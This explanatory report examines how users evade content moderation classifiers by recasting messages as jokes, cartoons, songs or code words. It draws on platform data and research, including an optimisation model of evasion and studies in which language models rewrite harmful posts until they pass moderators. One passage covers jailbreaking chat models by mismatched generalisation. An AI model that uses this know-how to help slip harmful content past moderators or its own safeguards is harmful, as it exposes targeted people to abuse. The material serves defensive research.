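# Genre and style shifting as a way to evade content moderation classifiers

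## What style shifting is and how automated moderation works

Style shifting means changing the genre, tone, medium or vocabulary of a message while keeping its meaning for the intended audience. People do this for many reasons, one of which is to get past a content moderation classifier. The classifier is a model that scores each post against a rule, and the platform acts on the post if the score passes a threshold. Evasion succeeds when the audience still understands the message but the score stays below the threshold.

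Suppose an astronomy forum bans the claim that the Moon is cheese and removes any post that its classifier scores above 0.8. Four users each make the claim in a different way. The scores are invented.

| Form | Post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | "The Moon is a ball of cheese." | 0.96 |
| Joke | "Why did the astronauts pack crackers? They knew where they were landing." | 0.41 |
| Cartoon caption | An astronaut holds a grater over a crater: "Say when." | 0.07 |
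| Song line | "Big old wheel of cheddar, shining on the bay" | 0.58 |

The forum removes only the plain sentence. Anyone who knows the cheese theory will understand the other three through common ground, the knowledge that a speaker and an audience share. The classifier in this example processes only text, so it can score only the cartoon's two words. The forum could catch the song by lowering its threshold to 0.5, but it would then also remove a review of a picture book about a mouse who wants to eat the Moon if that review scored 0.6.

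### How a platform checks a post

A large platform has roughly five ways of catching a post, some of which run side by side. The first is usually matching against known files. Software reduces an image or video to a short string of data, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that reviewers have already judged. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with platforms on terrorist content, explains that a cryptographic hash changes completely after even a tiny alteration to the file. Companies have therefore tended to use perceptual hashing, which gives similar files similar hashes. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide for people who work in moderation, points out that the match still gets less certain the more a copy differs from the original.

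A freshly drawn cartoon or a new song has no counterpart on file, so matching cannot catch its first appearance. Once a reviewer adds it to the bank of known files, the platform can remove later copies automatically. Mistakes spread the same way. A Meta reviewer wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and Meta then removed it across Facebook. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. (The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

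Word lists are simpler. A rule flags any post that contains a listed term, regardless of context. It misses jokes, code words and drawings that avoid the term, but flags a plain post that uses the term to complain about abuse.

All kinds of style shift can affect classifiers. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that the company's classifiers only make predictions, for example that a post is hate speech. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. The classifiers learn from thousands of human decisions, so their scores are likely to be unreliable for styles that rarely appear among those decisions. Classifiers can also miss context that nobody tried to hide. Meta's systems removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post after a nudity classifier flagged it, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese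 at the top of the image.

Companies adjust the threshold. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza under four of its policies, including hate speech and violent content. The Oversight Board found that this made Meta less likely to miss violations but also led it to remove a great deal of content that broke no rule. In one case, Meta relied on a classifier score alone both to remove a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and to reject the user's appeal.

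Meta is now replacing part of this system with language models. Its older tools sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that the new systems can understand regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. Its early results cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they provide little evidence of how the systems handle jokes or songs. The Oversight Board's co-chairs replied that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They based this on experience and offered no test of the new models. Guard models, which screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, have a similar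 problem.

Human reviewers should be able to give irony and allusion a fair reading, but many posts never reach them. Meta says its technology handles some user reports without human involvement, including by taking no action. Even when a post reaches reviewers, they may not see enough of it. In one case, Meta removed a poem that its author had spread across several images, and the Oversight Board attributed the error partly to reviewers being unable to see all the images.

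Finally, platforms act against accounts for how they behave, which includes who runs them, whether they work together and how they post. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, and broke up an Iranian network in which fake "creator" personas produced content and "amplifier" accounts spread it. Rewriting a message as a song does not hide that the same people run the accounts. Style matters only indirectly, where a platform counts an account's past violations, because a post that the earlier checks missed is not counted.

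### Four families of shift, and typing tricks

With humour and irony, including sarcasm and satire, the audience has to infer the speaker's claim. A punchline may only work if the listener fills in what was left unsaid. Taken literally, the words may be harmless or even state the opposite of what the speaker means.

Cartoons and animations express the claim in drawn pictures, often with a caption. Many memes work this way. The picture and caption may be hostile only in combination, so a system that scores them separately can miss the hostility.

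Users can put a claim into lyrics, rhyme or a tune that already has a meaning for the audience. Moderation systems that process only text need a transcript to analyze the lyrics, and the transcript won't include the tune. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this in communities that promote eating disorders, where users convey their message through images and sounds, alongside text or instead of it.

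Slang and code words change the vocabulary. The Oversight Board's examples include "unalive" for death, "accountants" for sex workers and "dinner parties" for anti-vaccine Facebook groups. Each substitute is a readable word or phrase, and a filter that blocked "accountant" would mostly affect real accountants. The four families often overlap, as in a cartoon with a song on its soundtrack.

Style shifting differs from typing tricks such as writing a dollar sign for an "s". A typing trick keeps the word and changes its characters, so a program with a table of common substitutions can often change them back. Such a table can't recover a message that has been rewritten as a joke. Algospeak is wording altered so that people understand it and automated moderation does not, and it includes both typing tricks and code words. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) treats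 respellings and code words as separate strategies and studies the trade-off between being understood and avoiding detection. Because algospeak covers both, a result about it in general may rest largely on respellings and tell us little about cartoons or songs.

### Recall, precision and over-blocking

Take a platform with 1,000 posts, of which 100 break a rule. Its classifier flags 75. (These counts are also invented.)

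| | Breaks the rule | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 885 | 925 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. If 100 posts break the rule and the classifier flags 75 posts, 60 of them correctly, its recall is 60% and its precision is 80%. The other 15 flagged posts are examples of over-blocking, the removal or flagging of content that the rules allow.

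Now suppose users rewrite 30 of the caught posts as songs that the classifier misses. Recall falls to 30%. Precision also falls, to 30 of 45, or 67%, because the 15 harmless posts are still flagged. If the platform lowers its threshold until it catches the songs again, it may also flag 60 more harmless posts, including posts by people who never used style shifting. Recall would then return to 60%, but precision would drop to 60 of 135, or 44%.

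Platforms publish some of these numbers. Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of the content it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. Meta had earlier said that wrong removals made up less than 0.1% of all content posted, but precision is measured only against the content Meta acted on, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

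Recall figures are harder to find. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) states that, for most kinds of violation, technology finds more than 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives TikTok's equivalent figure as 99.3% for July to September 2025, when TikTok removed about 204.5 million videos and later reinstated almost 9 million. Neither percentage measures recall, because both leave out the rule-breaking posts that the company never acted on, including any that evaded moderation as a joke or song.

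### Three reasons why a styled post stays online

A post may stay up because the classifier missed it, meaning the post broke a rule but scored too low to be flagged. The rules may also permit the post, since platforms make room for satire and art, and a cruel cartoon may be allowed. Or the platform may have left the post up after users reported it or staff looked at it. A better classifier helps mainly in the first case. The other two call for different rules or better enforcement of the existing ones.

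Moderation disputes are often entirely about whether a post is satire. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals. Eight in ten of those users added context when given the option, and one in three of those who did chose "it was a joke", which comes to nearly 1.9 million claims of humour in a month. The Oversight Board does not report how many of these claims were true, or how many of the true ones involved posts that still broke the rules. Humour is also not a general defence, since Meta's rule against encouraging suicide expressly covers fictional content such as memes.

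That rule was at issue in Poland in April 2023, when a Facebook user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a pun that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Eleven users reported the post a total of 12 times. Meta's automated system closed ten of the reports without human review, partly because the post had low severity and virality scores. Human reviewers assessed the other two reports and found no violation, and another review on appeal reached the same result. The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* blames enforcement, since the written rules already prohibited the post. Meta replied that its reviewers had strictly applied their internal guidelines.

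In December 2021, a Facebook page posted an animated film from Croatia, an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* that likened ethnic Serbs to vermin. It drew over 380,000 views and 397 reports, but Meta did not remove it until the Oversight Board took up the case. About 40 moderators had decided that it broke no rule. The Board concluded that they seem to have read the hate speech policy as requiring an explicit comparison, while the film only implied one. Meta at first said that the film violated the spirit of the policy but not the letter, which would make it permitted content, but the Board disagreed. A researcher who found the film online and counted it as a classifier failure would have been wrong, because it stayed up after moderators decided to allow it.

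### From Aesopian language to algospeak

People disguised messages from censors long before classifiers existed. The nineteenth-century Russian writer Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin called his own late style "Aesopian language" because he satirised society through allegory, as in Aesop's fables, to get his work past the tsarist censor. Writers under Soviet censorship kept up the practice. These writers faced human censors, who might well see through the allegory, whereas algospeak is meant to get past a machine. Fillies and colleagues stress that algospeak users want a broad human audience to understand them.

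The word "algospeak" dates from about 2021 and is mainly associated with TikTok. Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug published an early interview study of algospeak in 2023. They collected 70 examples, searched TikTok for people who used them, wrote to 198 creators and interviewed 19, most of them in the United States. The creators made videos about sex education, LGBTQ+ life, autism, books and pole dancing, all subjects that TikTok's guidelines allow. They described the moderation as blind to context, random, inaccurate and biased against marginalised groups. One creator who taught about sexual assault said that TikTok took down a video for harassment after she wrote out the word "harassment", but left it up when she disguised the word. Several creators thought that altered spellings soon stopped working and that entirely new words lasted longer. Klug made the same point in *How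 journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, saying that people move on to new codes, images or gestures as the platform starts to detect old ones.

The interviews are good evidence of why people use algospeak, but they provide only weak evidence that it works. The researchers recruited only people who already used it, and those people inferred TikTok's rules from what happened to their own videos. One estimated that disguise worked 90% of the time. Another was surprised that anyone disguised talk about abortion law, and doubted that TikTok was checking for it. The digital rights group EFF calls such beliefs "folk-theories". A linguist told the University of Illinois that TikTok publishes totals but no statistics on which communities lose posts, so creators have little other information about how it moderates.

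People also disguise words for reasons other than evading a filter. Some users do it so that only certain people will understand them, according to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024). In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that the wordplay had spread to videos that were unlikely to be removed, where users employed it to be creative, comment on society or show political allegiance.

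The Martlet's *TikTok language's impact on the way we discuss serious issues is dangerous* reports that the linguist Adam Aleksic doubts anyone can tell from outside the platform whether algospeak evades anything. Captions with odd words and emoji may hold viewers' attention better, in which case TikTok's recommendation system would show those videos to more people even if it suppressed nothing. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change only the wording of a post and see what the moderation system does.

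## A formal model of evasion by style

A classifier learns features that separate the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. Some of these features accompany the harm in those examples but don't make a message harmful, so a writer can lower a post's score by rewording it to remove enough of them.

### Surface cues and shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. In its best-known example, an image classifier seemed to recognise cows but failed when the cow stood on a beach, because it had learned to rely on grass. Ordinary testing does not reveal this, since the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and also show cows on grass. Collecting more pictures doesn't solve the problem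 either, because most of the cows in them will also be on grass.

If most hateful posts in a training set contain slurs, a classifier that mainly detects slurs will do well on other posts from the same set. But it will make much the same mistakes as a word list, such as missing a hateful joke that contains no slur.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured how much two toxicity classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa models trained on a public set of online comments, depend on such cues. They found ten surface patterns associated with the "toxic" label, including insults, exclamations, frequent use of "you" and mentions of religion or race. They then used a language model to rewrite comments to remove the patterns without changing whether the comment was toxic. The classifiers' toxicity scores fell by an average of between 24 percentage points, when exclamations were removed, and 67, when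 insults were removed. A human reviewer checked 50 rewrites and found that 49 had kept their label.

These figures are upper limits, because a rewrite often removed several patterns at once. Part of the fall may be justified, since removing an insult can make a comment milder even if it still counts as toxic. The method finds only patterns that a short line of code can test for, so it cannot detect dependence on style as such. BERT and RoBERTa are also much older and smaller than the language models that Meta is now introducing.

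The same dependence causes over-blocking. The BERT classifier classified 93% of comments correctly overall, but only 59% in its worst group, where a group is the comments that share a label and mention the same identity. Retraining its last layer on balanced examples raised worst-group accuracy to 72% and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) attributes both kinds of error to shortcuts in models trained to resist attacks on AI agents. Those models missed 73–86% of attacks that lacked the usual cues and wrongly refused 25–71% of harmless content. Guard models learn shortcuts too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) linked one to an imbalance in training data and reduced its effect without retraining the models.

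### Mismatched generalisation

Language models that answer requests have a related weakness. They get most of their abilities from pretraining on an enormous range of text, but the safety training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests covers far less. When a request falls outside the range of the safety training but inside the range of the pretraining, the model understands it and answers as if it had no safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this "mismatched generalisation". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes a new test of the idea.

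Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the models they tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used the hypothesis to design attacks, and the success of many of these attacks supports it only indirectly.

A shortcut is a misleading cue that the system has learned, and the evader removes it. In mismatched generalisation, the safety training included too few examples of some kind of input for the model to learn anything useful about it. In both cases an unfamiliar style gets past the defence, but this helps the evader only if the recipient can still understand the message. When someone asks a language model for something harmful, the recipient is the model itself. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They don't expect larger models alone to solve the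 problem, because a larger model can interpret more kinds of input, and the safety training has to cover them all.

### The trade-off between being understood and being caught

Fillies and colleagues express this comparison between recipient and detector as a formula. They start from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation, in which speakers shape their words for the people they address while bystanders may overhear. They apply this account to algospeak, with the classifier as the bystander.

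Let d be the amount by which a writer has altered a message. Understandability, U(d), is the share of the audience that can still recover the original meaning. Detectability, D(d), is the probability that the detector flags the message. Fillies and colleagues propose that both fall along S-shaped curves, which drop slowly at first, then steeply, then level off near zero:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

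D(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − b)))

Here a is the audience's midpoint, the level of alteration at which half the audience understands the message, and b is the detector's midpoint, the level at which it flags half the messages. The slope k sets how steeply both curves drop. The original model allows two different slopes, but using one keeps the algebra simple.

The evader wants the message to get past the detector and still be understood, so they choose the d that maximises U(d) × (1 − D(d)). This product is low for a plain message, which the detector catches, and for a heavily altered one, which hardly anyone understands.

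The numbers below are illustrative. The slope is 1.5 and the audience's midpoint is 3. The table compares a weaker detector (midpoint 2) with a stronger one (midpoint 4). "Gets through" is the product that the evader tries to maximise.

| Alteration d | Audience understands | Passes weaker detector | Gets through | Passes stronger detector | Gets through |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
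| 1 | 95% | 18% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 41% | 5% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 68% | 68% | **46%** | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 82% | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| 3.5 | 32% | 90% | 29% | 32% | **10%** |
| 4 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 50% | 9% |

The evader does best at d = 2.5 against the weaker detector, where about 46% of the message's potential gets through, and at d = 3.5 against the stronger one, where only about 10% does.

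With equal slopes, the best point always lies halfway between the two midpoints. Maximising the product is the same as minimising its reciprocal, which multiplies out to

1 + e^(k(d − a)) + e^(−k(d − b)) + e^(k(b − a)).

The last term does not depend on d. The two middle terms have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at d = (a + b)/2. The share that gets through at that point is

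[1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)/2))]².

For a given slope, the share of the message's potential that gets through depends only on the gap between the midpoints a and b, which reflects how the detector's ability to interpret the message compares with the audience's. If a and b are equal, a quarter still gets through, whatever the slope.

Fillies and colleagues write that the best point is typically just below the level at which most of the audience stops understanding. When the slopes are equal, the best point is below that level only if the detector's midpoint is lower than the audience's. Against the stronger detector in the table, the evader does best by going past the audience's midpoint and losing about two thirds of the audience.

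The formula accounts for evasion but not over-blocking, so a low share is weak evidence of good moderation unless precision is also measured.

### What common ground changes

Common ground raises the audience's midpoint, because people who share references, or who have seen the same code many times, can understand more heavily altered messages. If the audience's midpoint rises from 3 to 4 while the weaker detector's stays at 2, the evader's best result rises from 46% to 67%. It falls back to 46% if the detector's midpoint also rises by 1.

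The same code can therefore work in one community and fail in another. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared how well children, parents, professional moderators and four language models understood slang phrases used by people born from 2010 onwards and recognised risks in them, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*. The comparison tests the audience and the detector on the same material, but it uses existing slang and does not vary the amount of alteration.

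Moderators can also give a detector some of the missing common ground. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, describes earlier work on dog whistles, which are phrases with a hidden meaning for insiders. In that work, language models explained the hidden meanings better when the prompt included cues such as a definition of a dog whistle.

### Testing the two curves

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that GPT-4o classified them as misinformation. GPT-4o then picked the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its classification. A researcher altered these words in order of importance, using seven strategies: respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as another real word, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrase, code words and sound-alike spellings. The researcher applied each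 strategy to every sentence at five levels, altering from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence, which produced 700 items.

Seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation (detection) and tried to reconstruct the altered words (understanding). A reconstruction counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

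Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction fell significantly in 33. (The paper's tables mark 45 and 34 combinations as significant, but the pattern is the same.) Familiar respellings did little to prevent detection. Even at the highest level of non-word respelling, GPT-4o mini flagged more than 80% of the sentences, but it missed 80% of them when they contained four code words. Code words were also the hardest alteration to reconstruct, and GPT-4o mini reconstructed only 40% of sentences with a single code word.

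The fitted midpoints allow a direct comparison of the two curves. The table gives the lowest and highest midpoints among the seven models, in levels of alteration. A value of 5.1 appears to be the ceiling of the fitting procedure.

| Strategy | Midpoint for reconstruction | Midpoint for detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code words | 0.5 to 1.2 | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| Emoji | 0.8 to 4.3 | 3.1 to 5.1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.8 to 2.8 | 3.4 to 5.1 |

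With all three strategies, every model stopped being able to reconstruct the words before it stopped being able to detect the misinformation, which corresponds to the stronger detector in the worked example. The fitted code-word curves for GPT-4o mini imply that at most about 3% of a message's potential gets through.

This result is more likely to mean that reconstruction is a poor measure of what an audience understands than that code words hardly work. The models were given each code word without the shared background a community would have, and a reader can follow a paraphrase without being able to name the exact word it replaced. No human readers took part, so the experiment cannot show where the audience's curve lies.

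The detection curve may be too high as well. All 20 sentences were misinformation, so a model that flagged anything odd-looking would have scored well. Fillies and colleagues suggest that this may have happened with emoji, which the models could flag without recovering the meaning. Another design choice tended to lower the curve, because the researcher altered the words that GPT-4o identified as most important, and ordinary users have no such list.

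The experiment covered one topic in English, with only six points on each curve, including the plain sentence. Using language models as both audience and moderator makes the two curves less independent than they would be on a platform. The results support the claim that alteration tends to reduce both detection and reconstruction, but they don't measure how much evaders gain in practice.

### A test with human judges

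Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a very similar product to score rewrites of real posts in *EvoHarmBench*. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts, including spam, gambling adverts and abuse, that platforms' moderation had missed and users later reported. A language model rewrote the posts over twelve rounds, using feedback from the moderating model. Each rewrite's score combined whether it passed moderation with how recognisable its harmful intent remained, as judged by a language model.

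Fillies and colleagues multiply two averages, while Jian and colleagues multiply the two results for each rewrite and then average the products. The second method is closer to what an evader achieves, because the rewrites that pass the classifier may be the ones readers can't follow.

Seven large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed an average of 38% of the collected posts before any rewriting. After twelve rounds, 80% of the rewrites evaded detection and kept a recognisable meaning. The alterations hindered the detectors more than the audience, which is the opposite of what the COVID-19 experiment implies for code words.

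Human annotators also judged 438 rewrites that had passed, and found that 356 (81%) still conveyed the harmful intent. The researchers deliberately sampled both high-scoring and low-scoring rewrites, so 81% is not an estimate for all rewrites. The low-scoring ones are more informative, because the annotators still recognised the intent in 128 of the 166 that the language model had judged no longer recognisable. A language model can therefore badly underestimate what people understand, which is the suspected flaw in the reconstruction task. However, the annotators had to say whether the original intent survived, so they may have known what to look for when ordinary readers would not.

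The 80% figure also depends on which model does the rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the success rate was 73% with the standard rewriting model, 40% with Qwen3-32B and 12% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused or produced harmless text. The rewrites included typing tricks as well as metaphors, so the result does not measure style shifting alone. Jian and colleagues also did not include harmless posts, so the moderators' precision is unknown.

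When rewrites tuned against one moderator (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) were submitted to the other two, 49–55% still succeeded. This is consistent with the models relying on some of the same surface cues, although the test did not identify any.

### What the model leaves out

Fillies and colleagues tested seven strategies, none of which is a joke, a cartoon or a song. Their scale counts altered words, so it is hard to extend to a change of genre. A sarcastic post or a wordless cartoon has no obvious value of d. Researchers can still measure how many people understand a particular cartoon and how often it passes the classifier, but they can't place it on a curve between a respelling and a song.

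The model also assumes that altering a message can only make it less effective with its audience, but humour can increase its reach. Suppose that, against the stronger detector in the worked example, the altered message is a joke that three times as many people see because others share it. The 10% that gets through would then equal about 31% of the original audience. A comic version could therefore be worthwhile for the evader even when the detector recognises the claim more reliably than the audience does. Humour may also distract people from the claim, so it could either strengthen or weaken the message overall.

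The formula also describes only one audience and one detector at a single moment, but a code word that spreads becomes familiar to both. The word becomes more useful to the evader if new readers learn it faster than the platform does, and less useful if the platform learns it first. Fillies and colleagues describe this process as a continuing spiral, but their formula does not include it.

Finally, the formula assumes that the evader wants as many people as possible to understand. A group that wants only its members to understand loses nothing when outsiders are confused, so it can alter its messages much more. Someone whose account is close to suspension also has reason to alter messages beyond the formula's optimum, because they could lose the account if another message is removed.

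## Controlled tests of text classifiers on sarcasm, slang and coded words

Researchers can test how a classifier handles sarcasm by collecting sarcastic and literal posts, asking people to label each one as hateful or harmless, and counting the classifier's mistakes on both kinds. This doesn't require a scale for how much a post has been altered.

### Early tests: insults, spelling and negation

The first tests are now mainly of historical interest. Several concern Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a comment is. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on 31 December 2026.

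Soon after Perspective's launch, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested nine insulting sentences from the tool's demonstration website, where they scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity. Misspelling the insults, or breaking them up with punctuation or spaces, lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. Negated versions of the original sentences, with "it's stupid" changed to "it's not stupid", for example, still scored between 65% and 84%. Perspective evidently relied more on the insulting word than on how the sentence used it. Nine sentences are too few to show how common the problem was.

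A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, retested the misspelled sentences, which now scored between 38% and 94%, so Google had apparently updated the service. Changing the spacing and adding one friendly word still brought all nine scores below 40%. Adding a swear word to four harmless sentences, such as a compliment about food, produced the opposite error, raising their scores from at most 6% to at least 68%.

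Most of that paper is about classifiers from academic research. Six of them had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.86 on new texts from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.11 to 0.51 on other hate speech datasets. (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.) One classifier passed 89% of rude but non-hateful tweets, while the others passed 23–40%, because its vocabulary was small. Over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text. A classifier like that would probably also pass hateful slang that it had not seen in training.

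Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) made this kind of testing systematic in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups. Eighteen groups contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain similar wording that isn't hateful, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Perspective's results from December 2020 included the following.

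| Type of test case | Correctly classified |
|---|---:|
| Openly hostile description of a group | 96% |
| Hostility that the sentence only implies | 85% |
| Hate with altered spelling (five tests) | 68–89% |
| Reclaimed slurs, used by the group they once insulted | 28% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 16% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | 4% |

Perspective had become much better at handling altered spelling since 2017, but not at handling negation. Two BERT classifiers also struggled with harmless uses of hateful wording, and they recognised only 71% and 61% of the implied hostility.

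Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and they wanted only cases with a clear answer. Good results on HateCheck are therefore little evidence that a classifier can handle sarcasm.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them. Google updated Perspective again in 2022, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious gaps using a new set of difficult examples. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since Hosseini's paper. This conflicts with Gröndahl and colleagues' finding on spelling, but *Not-in-Perspective* is about negation, where HateCheck also found a severe weakness. Platforms are now making a larger change by turning to language models, which can follow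 a written policy.

### Sarcastic hate in Turkish

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) is the most direct test of sarcasm. It uses 479 entries about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site where users write short entries under a shared title. Three native speakers labelled each entry for both hate and sarcasm. If an entry was sarcastic, they worked out what the writer meant and then judged whether that meaning was hostile to the group. An entry that mockingly praised refugees could therefore count as hateful, and a joke about who really rules the world could count as harmless.

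Metin and Keküllüoğlu then tested four classifiers, made by training two BERT-type models, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two existing Turkish hate speech datasets (SU-HS and one by Mayda and colleagues). They repeated the training five times and averaged the results. They also asked two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to judge the entries from a definition of hate speech, without examples. All the models saw the title as well as the entry.

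The table shows the share of entries that each system flagged as hateful. For hateful entries, this share is the recall. The shares for harmless entries are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| System | Literal hate (154 entries) | Literal, harmless (124) | Sarcastic hate (94) | Sarcastic, harmless (107) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERTurk, SU-HS data | 79% | 15% | 37% | 14% |
| BERTurk, Mayda data | 82% | 20% | 40% | 23% |
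| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS data | 68% | 9% | 29% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda data | 66% | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 26% | 82% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 42% | 76% | 60% |

The trained classifiers mostly failed by missing hate. Their recall fell from 0.66–0.82 on literal hate to 0.29–0.40 on sarcastic hate, while three of the four flagged about as many harmless entries as before. All four missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, and they missed 23 entries in all 20 training runs. The missed entries often contained mock praise, apparent approval or an implied threat. Sarcasm would help someone get hostile messages past these classifiers.

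GPT-4.1 still caught 82% of the sarcastic hate, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm. Its precision fell from 0.83 to 0.57, compared with the 0.47 it would have scored by flagging every sarcastic entry. Both language models wrongly flagged the same 46 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, many of which were political comments or criticism. In this case, sarcasm gives an evader little protection, and people who joke about politics are wrongly flagged.

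The two failures call for different remedies. The trained classifiers probably need examples of sarcastic hate, since their training data contained mostly literal hostility. The language models seem to detect hostility without reliably identifying whether it targets a protected group, so giving them more examples of sarcastic hate might only make them flag more entries.

GPT-4.1's high recall also overstates how well it handles sarcasm. Much of its advantage in recall on sarcastic hate came from flagging more entries of all kinds, including harmless ones. It flagged hateful literal entries 73 percentage points more often than harmless literal ones, but the gap for sarcastic entries was 27 points, only slightly more than the best trained classifier's 23.

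The sample is small, and Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose entries under titles where hostility was likely. The harmless sarcasm therefore comes from heated discussions about the same groups, and the models might do better on ordinary jokes. However, almost half of the sarcastic entries were hateful, far more than on most platforms. If one sarcastic post in ten were hateful and GPT-4.1's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 14%.

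The sarcastic entries are also not rewrites of the literal ones, so the two sets may differ in other ways that affect the scores. Nothing indicates that the writers were trying to evade moderation. Both language models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

### Coded language on TikTok, Bluesky and Google Maps

Researchers have tested newer models on coded language. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, and two annotators marked every expression that hid its meaning. They found at least one such expression in 45% of the posts. That share is high because the researchers searched partly for terms that people often use as codes.

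The researchers also wrote a taxonomy of eleven ways to hide a meaning, including respelling, giving an ordinary word a new sense and hinting at something without naming it. They put it in the prompts of three language models and compared the results with those from each of four earlier taxonomies and from a prompt with no taxonomy. They then repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews, about half of them coded, without adapting the taxonomy to Chinese. The table shows how often each model correctly decided whether a text contained coded language.

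| Model and texts | No taxonomy | Best earlier taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, English posts | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English posts | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4, English posts | 79.8% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Chinese reviews | 58.3% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Chinese reviews | 71.9% | 76.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4, Chinese reviews | 54.9% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

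The new taxonomy beat the best earlier one by about 1 to 4 percentage points. It beat using no taxonomy by 1 to 6 points on the English posts and by 8 to 12 on the Chinese reviews. But two of the four earlier taxonomies, including one based on Calhoun and Fawcett's study of TikTok, lowered the accuracy of all three models on the English posts. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute this to incomplete coverage, and a model given a partial list may indeed check only for what is on it.

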